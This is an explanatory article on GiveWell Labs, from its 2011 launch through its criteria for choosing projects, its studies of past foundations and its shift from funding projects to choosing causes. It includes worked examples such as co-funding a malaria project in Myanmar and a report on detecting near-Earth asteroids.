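# GiveWell Labs: the 2011 launch of research into broader philanthropy

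## Why did GiveWell start GiveWell Labs, and how was it meant to work?

GiveWell Labs was a research project that looked for good ways to spend charitable money in any field. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, opened it on 8 September 2011, renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and made it a separate organisation in 2017. It now gives money away under the name Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's ordinary research served people who wanted to give any amount to a charity they could trust. GiveWell Labs covered what that research left out, such as single projects, scientific research and fields GiveWell had never studied.

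### A shortage of charities

GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), charities published little that helped them choose, and the private foundations they asked refused to share what they knew. In 2007, two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and turned the group's part-time research into a full-time organisation. Its main product was a short list of top charities, which it recommended to the public because strong evidence showed that they helped people cheaply.

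Karnofsky (July 2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, described GiveWell's approach from 2007 to 2011 as passive funding of proven programmes. Passive funding supports an organisation's own plans without conditions, while in active funding the funder chooses or helps design a project and pays a charity to carry it out. GiveWell at first invited all kinds of nonprofits to show that their programmes worked. It found that the convincing evidence was about interventions, such as distributing insecticide-treated bednets, and that few charities had data of their own that added much. So it made a list of proven interventions and looked for charities that concentrated on them.

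A charity also needed room for more funding, meaning that extra money would pay for good work that would not otherwise happen. GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009) gives two examples of groups without it. Smile Train, which pays for cleft surgery, seemed to have more money than its doctors could use. The Aravind Eye Care System covered its free operations with fees from paying patients, so donations went to other things, such as spectacles. GiveWell argues that earmarking a gift doesn't solve this problem, because the charity can shift its unrestricted money elsewhere. GiveWell instead asked charities what they would do at several levels of income.

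VillageReach, which ran a vaccine supply system in Mozambique, answered that question best, and GiveWell ranked it first from 2009. Relying on VillageReach had become a problem by February 2011. GiveWell admitted that it was the only charity for which its staff could wholeheartedly raise money, and donors might fund its whole $4.4 million expansion within the year. The top priority in *GiveWell's plan for 2011* (Karnofsky 2011) was to find new top charities that could absorb at least $3 million between them.

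That month GiveWell also listed its possible tactics, starting with those closest to its existing method. Searching through other causes (a cause is a set of related problems, such as disease research or catastrophic risks) came near the end. Funding single projects came last, and GiveWell said it would like to avoid this because earmarks were unreliable and the donor and charity would want different things. When a reader asked whether GiveWell's own criteria were too rigid, Karnofsky partly agreed, but he would rather miss a good charity than recommend a weak one.

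Seven months later, the two tactics at the bottom of the list had become GiveWell Labs' programme. The main change was in the donors GiveWell knew. GiveWell wrote in its review of 2011 that before that year it had known one person likely to give $1 million or more. During 2011 it met several others, including Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it launched GiveWell Labs because of these contacts.

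GiveWell's old method was still finding charities to recommend. At the end of November, GiveWell (2011) announced two new top-ranked charities, the Against Malaria Foundation and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for intestinal worms. They replaced VillageReach because it had raised enough money for the time being, a reason the blog Marginal Revolution (2011) admired.

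Karnofsky did not conclude until July 2012 that GiveWell was unlikely to find more top charities soon. Proven interventions were few and mostly in global health and nutrition, and large funders often delivered them directly through governments. Charities rarely stuck to one intervention. GiveWell had expected nonprofits to set their own agendas, as companies do, but found them "constantly asking what agenda we wanted to fund." This is a good argument for active funding, but Karnofsky's forecast was too pessimistic, since GiveWell later counted GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, among its current and former top charities.

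### The launch and its two aims

In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) presented the new arm as a way to avoid two constraints. GiveWell had declared its areas of interest in advance and disqualified charities outside them. It had also had to recommend charities without knowing how much money they would receive as a result, so it needed groups that could use almost any sum well, and there were few such groups.

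GiveWell planned for GiveWell Labs to consider any giving opportunity, whatever its form or sector. It expected to spend about 25% of its research time on Labs over the coming year and the rest on its existing research into international aid charities. It would publish rankings of what it found, separate from its list of top charities. Donors had committed at least $1 million in advance, trusting GiveWell to find something worth the money. That was nearly as much as all the donations GiveWell had tracked to its top charities in 2009.

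Readers soon asked what "any" included. One asked whether a business could qualify. Karnofsky replied that it possibly could, if its expected returns were too low to attract an ordinary investor, and that the gift would then be the shortfall. Another reader asked what counted as a large positive impact, and whether big gains for a few people with a rare disease would qualify. Karnofsky saw no need for a formal definition. GiveWell valued human health, productivity and freedom, and he doubted that finer weightings would matter in practice. That seems too hasty for a programme open to every sector. A third reader, concerned largely about factory farming, had just proposed New Harvest, which develops meat grown without animals, and nothing in Karnofsky's list shows how to weigh that concern.

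Four days after the launch, Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, gave two aims: to find better giving opportunities and to become useful to people who give seven figures. GiveWell had found groups that might have done excellent work if someone had funded one whole project, but it could not send individual donors to them without knowing whether $1,000 or $1 million would arrive. Larger gifts also made up most of the money GiveWell influenced, because it influenced more $100 donors than $10,000 donors, but nowhere near a hundred times as many. People who gave more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had nothing to offer them.

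Karnofsky also set out the case for and against "issue-agnostic" giving, which commits to no field in advance. The case against it was that a funder who considers everything will struggle to apply consistent principles and may end up following whims, while a specialist learns from past failures, makes contacts and picks up unwritten evidence in one field.

One argument for this approach is that the choice of field may matter more than any later choice, yet newcomers make it when they know least. Karnofsky's view of the best cause had changed as he learned more. A field can also become less promising as other funders enter it. He guessed that medical research for poor countries had been a fine choice until the Gates Foundation arrived and took the best projects. Some opportunities may also go unfunded because they don't belong to a recognised sector.

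Karnofsky thought GiveWell could manage without deep expertise by asking other funders and specialists for their opinions, and by keeping its funding "low-touch", which meant giving money to people who already had ideas and leaving the work to them. The low-touch approach depended on there being good ideas that lacked only money, but the following year he found that many charities were waiting for a funder to tell them what to do.

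### From ideas to grants

The planned process had four steps, and GiveWell promised to publish its work along the way.

1. Collect general ideas and promising organisations from as many sources as possible. GiveWell would publish the list of sources, notes from important conversations and its reasons for dropping some ideas and keeping others.
2. Rank the ideas and look for people who could turn the best into proposals, each with a rough cost, a basic plan and someone to carry it out. GiveWell would publish every proposal it considered, with notes, and explain which ones it took further.
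3. Investigate the best proposals in depth. This meant talking to the people involved and to funders who had backed or rejected them, visiting sites, and reading budgets and technical reports. GiveWell would publish the materials and its notes on each option's strengths and weaknesses.
4. Recommend the winners and raise money for them, with the $1 million as a minimum.

GiveWell intended to let outsiders see which options it had considered and why it made its choices. It would withhold confidential material, and it did not promise to review every idea in detail or to choose by formula.

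The plan went only halfway towards active funding. GiveWell would pick the project, but it wanted the charity that carried out the work to have thought of it too. Its impression was that many foundations design their own strategies and treat grantees as contractors, which did not appeal to it, though it meant to study the history of philanthropy before ruling that out. (GiveWell later stopped going project by project and chose causes first.)

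### Five criteria

In October 2011 GiveWell listed what it wanted in a project:

- Upside, or the potential to go extremely well. A project might produce scientific knowledge that many others can use, or prove a model that can grow.
- High likelihood of success, meaning that the project would very probably do a respectable amount of good per dollar, judging by well-understood past cases.
- Accountability. The project should have specific deliverables, and GiveWell should have permission to publish updates on them, so that it could recognise a failure, discuss it in public and learn from it.
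- People in whom GiveWell had confidence.
- Room for more funding, so that GiveWell's money would pay for something that would not happen otherwise.

GiveWell had no formula for weighing these criteria. It broadly preferred projects that were strong on room for more funding, on either upside or likelihood of success, and on either accountability or people. It gave much less weight to attracting money from other donors, and would rather fund a great project alone than get a 100:1 match on a weak one.

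Read literally, the rule lets GiveWell fund a project that is unlikely to succeed and has no measurable results, provided it trusts the people running it, but Karnofsky didn't want many projects like that. When a reader suggested backing a large number of risky projects, as venture capitalists do, he answered that GiveWell would probably not have the money for that in the first year or two. Until it did, it would learn too little from a project that had a tiny chance of success and would produce nothing if it failed.

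GiveWell sees little upside in delivering bednets by established methods. Such a project can still qualify under the rule, because a high likelihood of success is enough without much upside, and nets are easy to count. GiveWell would still need to check whether another funder would have paid for the nets anyway.

GiveWell saw VillageReach as its model of a project with both qualities. It thought a gift to the charity in 2010 was very likely to do some good and might do an enormous amount. But by the time GiveWell published the criteria, VillageReach no longer met the funding condition for the coming year, because GiveWell had directed over $1.1 million to it in 2010 and covered its short-term needs.

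Much of VillageReach's expected upside lay in the hope that Mozambique's government would take over its system once VillageReach had shown that it worked. Karnofsky (2012), in *Accountability in Philanthropy*, reported that this hope had failed by February 2012. The evidence of past success also weakened. In mid-2012, GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach’s pilot project* pointed out that vaccination had also risen sharply in a neighbouring province where VillageReach had not run its pilot, and that pooled aid money might explain both rises. After VillageReach left its pilot province in 2007, its own surveys found 87.8% of one-year-olds there fully vaccinated in 2008 and 89.1% in 2010. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the system having been essential, although a national survey did find a decline by 2011. GiveWell no longer felt confident that the pilot had caused the improvement. It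 could reassess the evidence because VillageReach had shared its source data, so accountability had worked as GiveWell wanted.

GiveWell preferred a project with only a good track record to one with only great potential, though it might still back an untested project that did well on its other criteria. GiveWell's *Trading off upside vs. track record*, from January 2012, explains that likelihood of success is much easier to judge than upside. Even professional investors misjudge upside. Union Square Ventures liked Airbnb's team and product but turned it down because it could not tell how big the company would get. GiveWell hoped to find projects with both qualities in the "valley of death", where an approach has worked on a small scale but needs more testing before anyone will fund it on a large one.

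### Why not rank projects by expected value?

Three weeks before the launch, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky had argued against the obvious alternative, which is to estimate how much good each project would do per dollar, allow for the chance of failure, and fund the one with the highest estimate. He objected to taking a rough estimate at face value because it seems as likely to be too low as too high, though he supported doing the most good in expectation. For example, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Ranking charities by such estimates would also reward secrecy, since disclosing details could only lower an impressive theoretical figure.

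The remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect of a project before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the adjusted value is an average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{m_0/s_0^2 + m_1/s_1^2}{1/s_0^2 + 1/s_1^2}$$

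Here m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and m₁ and s₁ are those of the estimate.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that projects do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that someone estimates a new project at 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/100, so the adjusted value is (1 + 1) ÷ 1.01, or about 2. A second project with an estimate of only 5 units, but a standard deviation of 1, has a higher adjusted value of (1 + 5) ÷ 2, or 3, because its estimate is more certain.

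Karnofsky drew a stronger conclusion about the roughest guesses, where the error is as large as the estimate. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1). This peaks at one half when X is 1 and then falls, so beyond that point a wilder claim deserves less weight. He used this result against "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

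In November, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* extended the model to show that several independent estimates that agree need less downward adjustment than a single estimate. If four estimates put the invented project at 100, each with a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of their average is 5, and the project's adjusted value rises from about 2 to 4.8, ahead of its rival. Formal estimates tend to share data and assumptions, so they are seldom independent. Karnofsky preferred to check a charity's story from many angles.

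The most serious objections were to the choice of prior. Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments that a normal distribution makes extreme successes practically impossible, so someone who held that prior could never believe that smallpox vaccination had done vastly more good than ordinary charity. Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and suggested a lognormal one, which allows for much larger successes. He added that the broad result should hold under other distributions. Toby Ord, of the charity-recommending group Giving What We Can, thought that even a lognormal prior gave too little probability to the largest successes. This matters especially for GiveWell Labs, which was looking for those rare successes.

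How much to shrink an estimate is also sensitive to how widely charities differ. Another commenter, David Barry, started from a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5% of charities. He calculated that the expected typical cost per life saved would be about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, and about $260 if they span a factor of ten.

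Karnofsky would not state a prior. He thought a formula built only from what he could name and justify would leave out most of what he knew, and that it was better to offer an intuition openly and let readers argue with it. This fit poorly with GiveWell's promise that outsiders could judge the project's reasoning, because they could read the notes on every proposal and still not know how sceptical GiveWell had been at the outset.

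## How did it study other funders, and why did it turn from projects to causes?

GiveWell Labs began by looking at what other philanthropists had done. Karnofsky found that most books on philanthropy were guides to giving, and that few of the histories listed foundations' successes and failures. The best source he found was the *Casebook for The Foundation: A Great American Secret* (2007), in which Joel Fleishman and colleagues describe 100 of the most successful foundation initiatives since 1900.

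### A hundred success stories

In GiveWell's *Philanthropy's success stories* (March 2012), Karnofsky sorted all 100 cases in a spreadsheet by sector, type of grant and intended beneficiaries. He took the facts from the Casebook and warned that his notes were only loose impressions. He thought foundations could reasonably claim credit for some very large achievements, such as the research behind the Green Revolution in farming, the Pap smear, and schools and hospitals in the rural American South.

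Of the 100 cases, 14 impressed Karnofsky most. Nine of those were among the 22 that dated from before 1950, so he picked about two in five of the early cases and about one in sixteen of the later ones. One possible explanation was that government had crowded into the fields where philanthropists worked. US government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 0.92% in 1950 and 7.06% in 2009, and spending on education rose from 1.07% to 3.28% and then 6.16%. In 1927 the Commonwealth Fund could pilot a rural hospital programme, but Karnofsky saw few openings like that in his own time.

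The early cases may also look better because the effects of early foundations are easier to trace, as the historian Benjamin Soskis (2013) pointed out in *GiveWell Project Review*, a survey of the historical literature that GiveWell commissioned. There were few early foundations, they often had more money and expertise than the government in their field, and their archives are open. The growth of government may have left foundations less to do, or only made their work harder to see. The Casebook can't show which is true, because either would make the early cases look better.

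Karnofsky also asked why the beneficiaries of each project had not solved the problem themselves. In 18 cases the beneficiaries were disadvantaged people, and in 8 the beneficiary was the environment. Another 24 projects funded public research, which brings little of its benefit to whoever pays for it, and 27 were in education.

He often agreed that a foundation had chosen an important and overlooked problem, but he rarely saw a clever strategy that was crucial to its success. His intuition was still that "the choice of sector is the most important choice a funder makes." He allowed that this might only reflect what the Casebook covers. The Casebook is also a poor test of the idea because it includes no failures. If ten foundations had funded medical research and nine had failed through bad strategy, it would include only the tenth, whose success could then be credited to its choice of sector.

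Karnofsky acknowledged this problem. He also thought the Casebook credited foundations too readily. It implied, for example, that the Rockefeller Foundation's population research had slowed population growth, though there are stronger explanations for the slowdown. Its chapter on the Annie E. Casey Foundation's child welfare statistics made no case that publishing them had helped anyone. Caroline Fiennes, who was about to publish a book on giving, commented that in years of looking she had found only one foundation, Shell's, that had publicly sorted its grants into failures, middling results and successes. The Casebook is good evidence that foundations have sometimes done great things, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

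### Where foundations put their money

GiveWell then looked at what foundations were currently funding. *What large-scale philanthropy focuses on today*, published in May 2012, used two sets of data. For the first, the Foundation Center, which keeps a database of grants, supplied a sample from 2009 and 2010 worth about $20 billion, roughly half of a year's foundation giving. GiveWell regrouped the sample's 923 categories into 33. For the second, Good Ventures and a volunteer, Victoria Dimond, read the websites of the 100 largest independent US foundations and found usable descriptions of programmes on 82.

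| Area | Foundations working on it, out of 82 | Share of grant money |
|---|---|---|
| US schools and preschools | 46 | over 7% |
| US poverty | 42 | about 5% |
| Arts and culture | 30 | about 5% |
| US higher education | 25 | about 8% |
| Conservation | 25 | about 4% |
| Health care; biomedical research | 17; 14 | about 20% together |
| Climate change and energy | 14 | about 1% |

These areas received about half of the money, and much of the rest was hard to classify. Eight or nine foundations worked on each of four international fields, which included health and poverty in poor countries. Only four worked on immigration, two on open access to scholarship and one on disease surveillance.

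These counts depend heavily on how GiveWell drew the categories. It grouped together fields on which it already had firm views, such as services for poor Americans, and separated out anything it found interesting. GiveWell disclosed this and published the raw data, but the categories make the fields it liked look more neglected than they would under an even-handed scheme. The data also left out government spending, so a field with only one foundation might still have plenty of money.

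### Four marks of a good cause

In *Strategic cause selection*, also from May 2012, GiveWell described how it thought most large foundations worked. The founder or president picks broad areas "from the heart", the staff consult people in each field and write a strategy, and then they find and monitor grantees. GiveWell had little quarrel with the last two steps, but suspected that the first mattered most and got the least thought. It proposed to look for causes with four qualities:

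- A large gap between the world as it is and a clear picture of how it could be. In global health, rich countries already show that most people can have enough food and cheap, effective medicine.
- A shortage of people who could bring about the change by other means, such as paying for it themselves or putting pressure on a government.
- A shortage of other strong philanthropic funders.
- Good results from the strong funders already there, which suggest that the field could use more.

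The last two conflict. The Gates Foundation may already be funding the best projects in global health, but if it keeps finding excellent ones, there may be plenty left. GiveWell gave no rule for choosing between these two interpretations.

In another post from that month, which Coefficient Giving still publishes, GiveWell said it believed that no established philanthropist chose causes strategically, by listing all the options and comparing them on potential impact and underinvestment by others. GiveWell had little evidence for such a sweeping claim. Foundations' websites list their programmes but seldom explain how they rejected the alternatives. GiveWell had talked to some funders, including Paul Brest of the Hewlett Foundation, and had noticed how few books there were on philanthropy's record. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Casebook study, in which Karnofsky most admired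 the choice of cause. Either funders can choose well without a system, or the Casebook had left out the ones who chose badly.

### Learning from the Gates Foundation

GiveWell Labs had planned to make up for its lack of expertise by asking other funders for advice. Good Ventures went further and offered to pay for part of those funders' projects. It hoped to find projects it would otherwise miss and to learn how large funders choose and check their grants, according to its *Co-Funding with the Gates Foundation*. GiveWell helped Good Ventures decide whom to approach and what to fund.

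The Gates Foundation offered ten projects in nutrition, maternal and child health, family planning, tuberculosis and malaria. The cheapest was a $250,000 study of prizes for better ways to encourage breastfeeding. Good Ventures chose the most expensive, a $35 million malaria project in Myanmar run by the charity Population Services International (PSI), and contributed $1 million in 2012.

Malaria parasites are more likely to become resistant to artemisinin, the most effective malaria drug, if patients take it alone or stop too soon. Many people in Myanmar did both, often because they could not afford a full course. PSI subsidised pills that combined artemisinin with a second drug, so that a full course cost about as much as the partial course of artemisinin people usually bought.

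Good Ventures thought this project was the most likely of the ten to produce data on its own impact. The Gates Foundation's malaria team also clearly preferred it and said the project might have to shrink for lack of money. Both points in its favor later weakened. PSI had told GiveWell that the missing $7.5 million would buy extra drugs and tests. But according to GiveWell's *Conversation between Chris White (PSI Myanmar), Cari Tuna (Good Ventures)*, PSI could not predict in September 2012 how much more funding it would need, and by the following April GiveWell no longer believed there was a definite funding gap. Malaria was declining, PSI's first order of drugs was too large, and by early 2014 the project had spent less than planned.

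The data were disappointing too. GiveWell's *Update on co-funding grant to Population Services International Myanmar* (2013) reported that PSI's first household survey would probably be useless for measuring change, because most people could not say which drug they had taken. Surveys of drug sellers went better. GiveWell's *Update on co-funding grant to Population Services International Myanmar* (2016) reported that the share of sellers stocking artemisinin alone fell from 54% in 2012 to 10% in 2014. In the comparison areas it fell from 50% to 24%, but PSI's distributors supplied the subsidised drug there as well, so nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

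The UK's Department for International Development (DFID), another of the project's funders, paid for an outside evaluation. *Independent Evaluation of Artemisinin Monotherapy Replacement in the Private Sector* (2017) found that private sellers treated 60% of cases of the deadliest malaria badly enough to encourage resistance at the start of the project, and 40% at the end. It could not establish whether this had made a significant difference to resistance in Myanmar, which was the project's purpose. It also found that the project had lost 47% of the drugs and tests it bought, worth over $2.5 million.

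In *GiveWell Labs Update*, Karnofsky (2013) concluded that co-funded projects were hard to judge both before and after they were carried out. The information that was easy to get did not go deep enough, and the case for the gifts rested largely on the partner foundation's approval. GiveWell did learn that programme officers spend much of their time meeting people in their field and telling them what the foundation wants to fund.

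### Commissioning better history

GiveWell also decided to pay for research on the history of philanthropy, which it had not been able to find. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s History of Philanthropy/Philanthropy Journalism Project* suggested lists of 20 great successes and 20 great failures, with case studies to examine what else might have caused each outcome. GiveWell considered spending up to $250,000 on the work in 2013.

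Soskis started early that year by surveying existing histories. From a list of hundreds of sources, he picked the dozens that looked most useful, but only a handful dealt fully with impact. Historians often recorded that a government had taken over a foundation's programme but didn't ask whether the programme then helped anyone or whether the government would have acted anyway.

GiveWell's *The first case study from our history of philanthropy project* (2014) summarises his first case study, on Health Care for the Homeless. From 1983, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Pew Memorial Trust ran the programme to bring homeless people into local outpatient care, spending $25 million over four years on 19 local coalitions. In 1987 Congress included the programme in the McKinney Act, the first major federal law on homelessness in over half a century.

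Soskis called it "undeniable" that the foundations had helped to cause this. But he described the result as a convergence of their work with a campaign by advocates for homeless people, who had been pressing the federal government to act since earlier in the decade. When it did, the foundations had a tested model ready. In 2012, Karnofsky had listed this case among philanthropy's most impressive achievements, and people had repeatedly described it to GiveWell as one of the clearest. After reading Soskis, GiveWell thought the Casebook had overstated the foundations' role. If the Casebook did so even in one of its clearest cases, the other 99 may need discounting too, though one case can't show by how much.

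Soskis then studied the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Soskis (2015) wrote in *An Update on Open Philanthropy’s History of Philanthropy Project* that more important laws attract more people with a stake in them, which makes it harder for any one funder to claim a decisive part. Nearly everyone he interviewed was fairly sure that philanthropy had mattered but found it very hard to say how. A funder that wants to learn from the largest successes will therefore have the weakest evidence about them.

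### From charity to project to cause

By May 2013, GiveWell had switched from comparing projects to comparing causes. It had originally compared charities, but moved to projects when it opened GiveWell Labs because large organisations do many different things. A donor might want to fund one professor's research, for instance, without giving the university unrestricted money. GiveWell defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people working on them are likely to deal with one another and evaluating them requires overlapping knowledge.

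GiveWell's experience with the Cochrane Collaboration shows why organizing its research around individual projects did not work. Cochrane is an international, largely volunteer network that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. GiveWell relied on its reviews and knew them well. In April 2012 Kay Dickersin of the US Cochrane Center told Karnofsky that the centre was struggling to raise unrestricted money. He and a colleague visited in May and learned that it might not be able to keep even a minimal staff.

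After the visit, GiveWell still could not explain why nobody else was funding the work. If it was so valuable, some large funder should have wanted to support it. According to *US Cochrane Center (USCC) gets our first “quick grant” recommendation*, GiveWell and Good Ventures spent the next six weeks looking for a reason not to give. They asked the Gates and Hewlett foundations, the Wellcome Trust, three US government bodies and the World Health Organization. People generally respected Cochrane, but large funders tended to divide their money by disease, and training volunteers to review evidence did not fit any of their categories. GiveWell called the centre "structurally underfunded" and recommended $100,000, which Good Ventures paid.

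So even with an organisation it knew well, GiveWell had to survey the surrounding funders before it could judge one modest grant. That survey was useful beyond the grant. It taught GiveWell about medical meta-research, which is work to improve the incentives and practices of medical research, and meta-research became the first cause that GiveWell studied at length. (It later suspended that investigation. Open Philanthropy still gave the wider Collaboration a grant, mainly as "good citizenship", because GiveWell depended on Cochrane's reviews.)

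GiveWell's second reason was that there was no stock of fully planned projects to choose from. It had asked charities and foundations for their best unfunded ideas, and Karnofsky described their responses in *Challenges of passive funding* in April 2013. Some charities, including the vaccine alliance GAVI, wanted unrestricted money so that they could respond to events. Others, such as the Micronutrient Initiative, asked what GiveWell wanted to fund. The Wellcome Trust told GiveWell that few good projects were both fully planned and unfunded. Every proposal GiveWell had seen from a large organisation had been written for a particular funder.

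After GiveWell published a post on meta-research, a professor asked whether it would like a proposal for a new group in the field. He had long wanted to write one but had not known of a likely funder. A cause could therefore lack projects simply because nobody had offered to fund them, and a funder might have to commit to one for several years before it could see what was possible there.

This is a strong argument against judging a cause by the proposals already on the table, but accepting it weakened one of GiveWell's best checks. GiveWell could ask what the next million dollars would buy at a charity, but for a cause it had to estimate room for more funding from the size of the problem and the number of other funders. Karnofsky accepted that such estimates might be rougher. One reader, Sarah Caldwell, worried about funders who shape the work themselves. She argued that the Gates Foundation's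 push for small schools had used up districts' time and energy, so a failed project could leave people worse off. Karnofsky agreed that this was a real danger, though he thought passive funding could also do harm if it supported a reckless organisation.

GiveWell saw ways to give well besides its earlier search for proven interventions. A funder could back outstanding people, but this was hard to do on a large scale without knowing them personally. GiveWell noted that nearly every major foundation organised its giving by cause. It copied this approach but tried to improve on how the foundations chose their causes. For each cause, it would ask what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it.

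### The method in 2025

Coefficient Giving still asks those three questions. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), which draws on the 2012 post, uses three criteria in place of the four marks. Importance covers how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness combines two of the 2012 marks, a shortage of other funders and a shortage of people who can solve the problem by other means. Tractability, or whether money can bring about progress, was not one of the 2012 marks, though GiveWell was using it a year later. Good results from other funders are no longer a separate criterion.

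Coefficient Giving now also puts much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to predict. Its example is its early support for campaigns to allow more house building, which have since won major changes to the law in New York and California. It will also enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough. This fits GiveWell's 2013 finding that a lack of ready projects was a poor sign of how much funding a cause could absorb. But the new weighting makes mistakes harder to spot, because slow progress in the first few years no longer counts for much against a cause. Coefficient Giving reviews its funds periodically and sometimes closes one, but it gives no rule for when to do so.

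Its main example of the method is lead poisoning, which it says causes over 1.5 million deaths a year. Philanthropists were spending only about $10–15 million a year on the problem before Coefficient Giving launched a fund for it in 2024. The fund gave out $42 million in its first year.

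## What did the early investigations of causes find?

GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs' first four causes in May 2012. It was "not at all confident" that these were the best four, and chose them partly for what its staff could learn from them.

- Global health and nutrition came first because GiveWell already knew the field. It hoped to pay large organisations to deliver one proven intervention, such as a vaccine, so that individual donors could support it in the way they already supported bednets. It also wanted other foundations to point out risky projects that they couldn't fully fund.
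- Scientific research accounted for many of philanthropy's most impressive successes, and a single discovery can help people all over the world for a long time. GiveWell guessed that philanthropists could pay for good work that governments and universities tended to overlook.
- Meta-research was promising because academics gained little from replicating studies or sharing data. Better incentives could therefore improve a great deal of research at once, and GiveWell knew of no foundation making a concerted push for them.
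- Global catastrophic risks are threats that could seriously harm people across the world, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Preventing one helps so many people a little that nobody has enough reason to pay for it, and no natural interest group lobbies governments to do so.

Catastrophic risks also looked neglected. Of the 82 foundations whose programmes GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats. Climate change was moderately popular, but none of the 82 worked on any other catastrophic risk.

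GiveWell didn't plan to fund political advocacy in the near future because it knew very little about it. Animal welfare and conservation ranked low because the staff cared mainly about helping people. A reader, Colin Rust, took this to mean that nobody can rationally compare these causes with helping people. He pointed out that GiveWell didn't accept the same reasoning from donors who simply loved education. The objection is fair, and GiveWell did later take up farm animal welfare.

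### Shallow and medium-depth investigations

A shallow investigation was a brief study of one cause to decide whether to look further. As of May 2013, GiveWell planned to spend about 20 hours on each, asking its three usual questions about the problem, the possible solutions and who else was working on it.

Karnofsky described the routine that August in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), the transcript of a phone call with four researchers who wanted GiveWell to think more about the distant future. To learn the experts' conventional wisdom, someone at GiveWell phoned two or three people who knew the field well, read whatever they sent and wrote a report. Karnofsky compared what GiveWell knew beforehand to what a reader might learn from one *New Yorker* article.

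In a medium-depth investigation, GiveWell asked much the same questions of about 30 people over several months, so that the answers depended less on whom it happened to phone. The standard had loosened by 2014, when Karnofsky used the term in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* for investigations involving five or more conversations.

The 20 hours were only a guide, and the report on climate change took much longer. According to GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013), staff were still discussing at the end of May 2013 whether to limit each study by time or by the questions it had to answer. They had a list of about 100 causes to study.

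GiveWell had published three shallow reports by then. It had published ten shallow reports and one medium-depth report by September 2013, and 19 shallow and two medium-depth reports by March 2014. It was publishing nearly two shallow reports a month, more than the one a month it had hoped for, but at that rate the full list would have taken about four more years. GiveWell had also hoped to hire contractors for the medium-depth work but couldn't find suitable ones.

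### The asteroid report

The March 2013 report on asteroids illustrates how the three answers affected a cause's priority. GiveWell looked at asteroids because a large enough impact could threaten human survival, and because scientists can calculate this risk much better than the risk of nuclear war.

The threat from asteroids looked small at first. According to Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), NASA had found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. It had also found 911 of an estimated 981 asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, which could do damage worldwide. None of the asteroids it had found threatened Earth in the next few centuries.

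Each asteroid that astronomers find and rule out as a threat lowers the expected number of deaths, which is the death toll of each possible impact multiplied by its chance in a given year. In the estimates GiveWell (2013) collected, expected deaths fell from about 1,000 a year before the search for large asteroids to 155 a year for the period after 2008. A 2010 National Research Council report put the figure at 91. These numbers are rough (the range around 155 was 36 to 813), but most of the known danger had gone.

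The second answer was expensive. The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit, wanted $450 million for a space telescope that would find 90% of asteroids more than 140 metres across. No private group had ever launched a deep-space satellite. Even if the telescope removed all the remaining risk for 50 years, it would save about 4,550 lives in expectation, at $99,000 each. The true cost per life would be higher, because the telescope would miss some asteroids, NASA would have found others anyway, and somebody would still have to deflect a dangerous one or evacuate the area. A philanthropist could instead lobby a government to pay for a telescope, but GiveWell didn't know what that would cost or how likely it was to work.

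The third answer was mixed. In 2005 Congress had told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids above 140 metres by 2020. NASA was spending about $20 million a year on the search and needed about $50 million to finish even by 2030, so there was a funding gap. But politicians from both parties had taken up the issue in February 2013, after a meteor injured many people in Russia, and GiveWell thought it was still on the government's agenda.

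GiveWell gave no verdict in the report, but together the answers make a weak case for a new funder. The estimates count deaths but make a large omission by giving no value to the future generations who would never exist if an impact wiped out humanity. Someone who cares a great deal about those generations could accept every number and still support the telescope.

### How the priorities changed

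By mid-2014 the order of priorities was quite different from the one GiveWell had announced two years before.

| Field | May 2012 | By mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and nutrition | Top priority | Commitments to foreign aid causes deferred to the end of 2015 |
| Scientific research | Priority | Commitments deferred to the end of 2015 |
| Meta-research | Priority | Medium-depth report on open science finished, but other causes preferred |
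| Global catastrophic risks | Priority | Commitments planned for 2014 |
| US policy | No grants planned | Commitments planned for 2014 |
| Factory farming | Low priority | Medium-depth study under way |

In March 2014 GiveWell said that committing to a cause would probably mean $5–30 million a year for several years, with at least one person spending much of their time on it. It hoped to choose one to three causes each in US policy and catastrophic risks.

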